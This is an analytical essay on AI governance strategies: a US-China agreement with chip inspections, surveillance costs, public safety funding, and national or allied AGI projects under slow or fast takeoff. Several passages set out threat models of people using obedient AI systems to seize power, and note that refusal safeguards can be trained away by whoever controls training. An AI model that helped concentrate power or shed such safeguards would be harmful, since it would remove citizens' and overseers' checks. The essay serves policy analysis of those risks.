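An agreement that both Washington and Beijing could accept is hard to design. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal kept the American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back. Better inspections wouldn't make the terms fair, because they only show whether a country is complying.

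Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, because the company expects AI to become powerful enough to let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but Carlsmith also considers permanent authoritarian rule a serious risk, and thinks supporters of restraint have been too unwilling to admit it.

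How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on what China is trying to do. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and do not aim to build AGI. If so, an American slowdown is less likely to let China reach superintelligence first. But China would also have less reason to admit foreign inspectors to prevent something it isn't trying to build, and its aims could change if another country came close to building it.

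China might also sign the deal and cheat. The planners give a secret Chinese project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would gain even if the project failed, because the deal would slow America. This is partly right, since a country that is behind benefits when everyone slows down. But the deal would slow China too, and Washington could prefer the deal to a race it expected to end in disaster.

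Inspection creates a further difficulty when a country wants permission to go ahead. Carlsmith points out that to prove a new model safe, an American company might have to show its methods to an international body, whose staff could pass them to China. A national aviation authority doesn't face this problem, because it can keep one manufacturer's secrets from another and doesn't build aircraft itself. An agreement that stops everybody is therefore easier to design than one that lets safe projects continue. Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years but doubts they could hold for decades.

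### How much surveillance the limits would need

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers the charge that Plan A would create a police state. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually either government could stop the chips remotely. He compares this to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those rules are a nuisance to doctors and patients but haven't turned the country into a dictatorship. There are also fewer chip factories than drug factories.

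Ordinary computers would stay outside the rules. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, and people can't easily replace it with many cheap ones. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and personal computers, and nobody could arrange that in secret.

That estimate is for today's algorithms. If the requirement fell threefold a year, the share would be about 0.1 per cent or less after four years. That would still be a very large number of devices, but a criminal network or a popular app might reach that many. Plan A provides for taxing consumer chips, or redesigning them so they can't train AI, if the total supply grows too large. Better algorithms could make such measures necessary even if the supply didn't grow.

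Research is harder to police than hardware. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be much more frightening than chip inspections. Alexander's answer to the objection is therefore good for the first years of Plan A, but it gets weaker the longer the controls have to last, which is another reason for the planners to set a deadline.

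Alexander admits that Plan A would directly reduce freedom in one way, because companies could no longer train new models and publish the weights after 2030. He thinks few would want to give away models that cost billions of dollars. Plan A would make companies publish their research instead, and its designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Alexander is less confident, partly because a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without requiring companies to publish their research.

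### Public money instead of rules

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that the United States should fund civilian work on AI that doesn't harm people rather than attempt a ban. He thought computing power was so important to armies that no ban could work among competing states, and that a country that tried one would only strengthen "the worst nations on earth". Even within one country, he thought it would be very hard to stop individuals from doing AI research. If a safe AI came first, he argued, it might help to prevent more dangerous ones.

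McGinnis also expected AI to shorten governments' response lag by helping them notice and understand new technologies sooner. He thought these technologies, including nanotechnology, were arriving faster than officials could assess them, and that an AI that analysed the evidence could warn of dangers. It could also show that some fears were unfounded, so that politicians didn't ban useful inventions. Plan A includes AI forecasters that advise voters and politicians, with a similar aim.

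The main weakness of McGinnis's proposal is that a careless company that doesn't need public money can ignore a public safety programme. McGinnis also thought people feared AI mainly because they expected machines to share human malevolence. But the machine Yudkowsky imagined, which fills the world with smiling dolls, would kill everyone without being malevolent. McGinnis's definition of a safe AI ruled out harm through stupidity, however, so the research he wanted would have covered this problem.

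The case for public money is more convincing when the money adds to other measures. A pause achieves little if nobody uses the time to learn how to make AI safe, and safety research would help even if governments never restrained anyone. Carlsmith rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

### A national or allied project

A state that wants more influence than grants provide might run the leading project itself. The best argument for this is that a single project could slow down without losing its lead to a domestic competitor. Suppose three American companies are a month apart and the leader is eight months ahead of China. If the leader pauses for more than a month, an American competitor overtakes it. If the state merges all three, the project can spend up to eight months on safety and still finish first. Carlsmith calls this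 "burning a lead".

An allied version would add other democracies. Carlsmith quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a coalition that would secure the chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily dominant, then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its strategy. Aschenbrenner similarly suggested that once America was clearly winning, it should offer China a deal that included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Winter and Bullock point out that such promises need channels for sharing sensitive information, which allies could set up now. China would have little reason to trust America's promise, since nobody could enforce it against a country with that much power.

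The extra months also help only if the project's leaders use them for safety. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, almost every team about to release the most advanced AI could have waited, and none did. A merged project might also alarm China into moving faster, which could shrink the eight months before anyone could use them.

The US government would have to choose between starting a project quickly with equipment it can't trust and losing much of its lead while it waits for secure equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that a project built from existing parts could contain components that China has secretly sabotaged. Chip manufacturing and packaging are also largely in Taiwan, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

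The greatest danger is probably that the project's owners could use it to seize power. Someone who wants to seize power illegally usually needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems did their work and obeyed one person, far fewer people could refuse. A regulator is less dangerous in this respect because it can forbid a model without having one of its own. Private companies can abuse AI too, but as long as there are several, a government and competing firms can resist any one of them.

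*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that a team separate from the project's risk managers estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. A geopolitical division would prepare for stolen weights, military threats and insiders trying to seize power. Another group would develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement. These precautions are sensible, but they would mostly operate inside the project, where a leader who wanted to take over could dismiss the people responsible for them. Congress and the courts would need their own access to the project, which would be hard to reconcile with extreme secrecy.

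Winter and Bullock suggest a technical safeguard: allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This might stop an official who had access only to the finished system, but it would be much less effective against someone who controlled the training and could remove the refusal.

Secrecy could also make a later agreement harder. Barnett notes that states may be unwilling to let inspectors into classified research programmes, and that even a country without a secret programme would have to convince its rivals that it had none. Moving the best AI into guarded government sites could therefore weaken the option to restrain AI that his other measures are meant to protect. A state that created a national project would be wise to agree on some form of foreign inspection before making the work secret.

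One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement thought that politics would lead to a government takeover of AI companies anyway. The reader argued that so many people dislike these companies that a presidential candidate could win votes from rivals by promising to seize them. The reader also doubted that the United States could make a deal with China while private firms owned the technology. But a government can license and inspect private companies under a treaty, which would preserve the advantage of having no single organization control every advanced AI.

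### If takeoff is slow, fast or far away

A slow takeoff strengthens the case for building capacity, because officials have time to use it to test rules, see who evades them and revise them. The case for a national project gets weaker, since a lead of a few months matters less when the takeoff lasts for years, and there is more time for somebody to abuse the project's power. Strict limits on chips could help at first, but better algorithms would make them less effective. A state that expected a slow takeoff would therefore have good reason to track hardware early but leave most decisions about models until it knew more.

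In a fast takeoff, only arrangements already in place would matter much. Officials could learn what was happening from a reporting system, but they would also need legal authority and a way to switch the machines off. A limit already in force would not need a new decision. Public research could help if it had already produced something developers could use, but a new grant would come too late. A national project would also have to exist already, because merging companies and securing buildings could take longer than the takeoff. An existing project might be able to stop within hours if its leaders wanted to.

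If people have overstated the danger, or superintelligence is decades away, the drawbacks of early state involvement matter more. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman, who argue that many decisions about chip exports depend on how close one thinks superintelligence is. If it isn't close, strict export controls may deprive American companies of a large market for little benefit. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that Plan A could delay useful inventions for no reason if AI never learns to improve itself rapidly.

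The case for an immediate limit depends more heavily on the danger being real than the case for a chip register does. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless governments restrain it. A chip register adds 10 percentage points to their chance of restraining it, and an immediate limit adds 30. The register then lowers the overall risk by 1 percentage point and the limit by 3. If the limit costs a hundred times as much, the register is far better value, though somebody who considers extinction worse than any economic loss may want both. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1 per cent, these benefits are a hundred times smaller. The register may still be worth having against smuggling and theft, but the limit is much harder to defend.

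A national project would be the worst of these mistakes. A state that sets up a reporting office can close it or give the staff other work if the danger turns out to be small. But if the state merges its AI companies into one secret organization, it may find that ordinary AI is still very useful for watching citizens and winning elections, and the people in charge will have little reason to give up the project.
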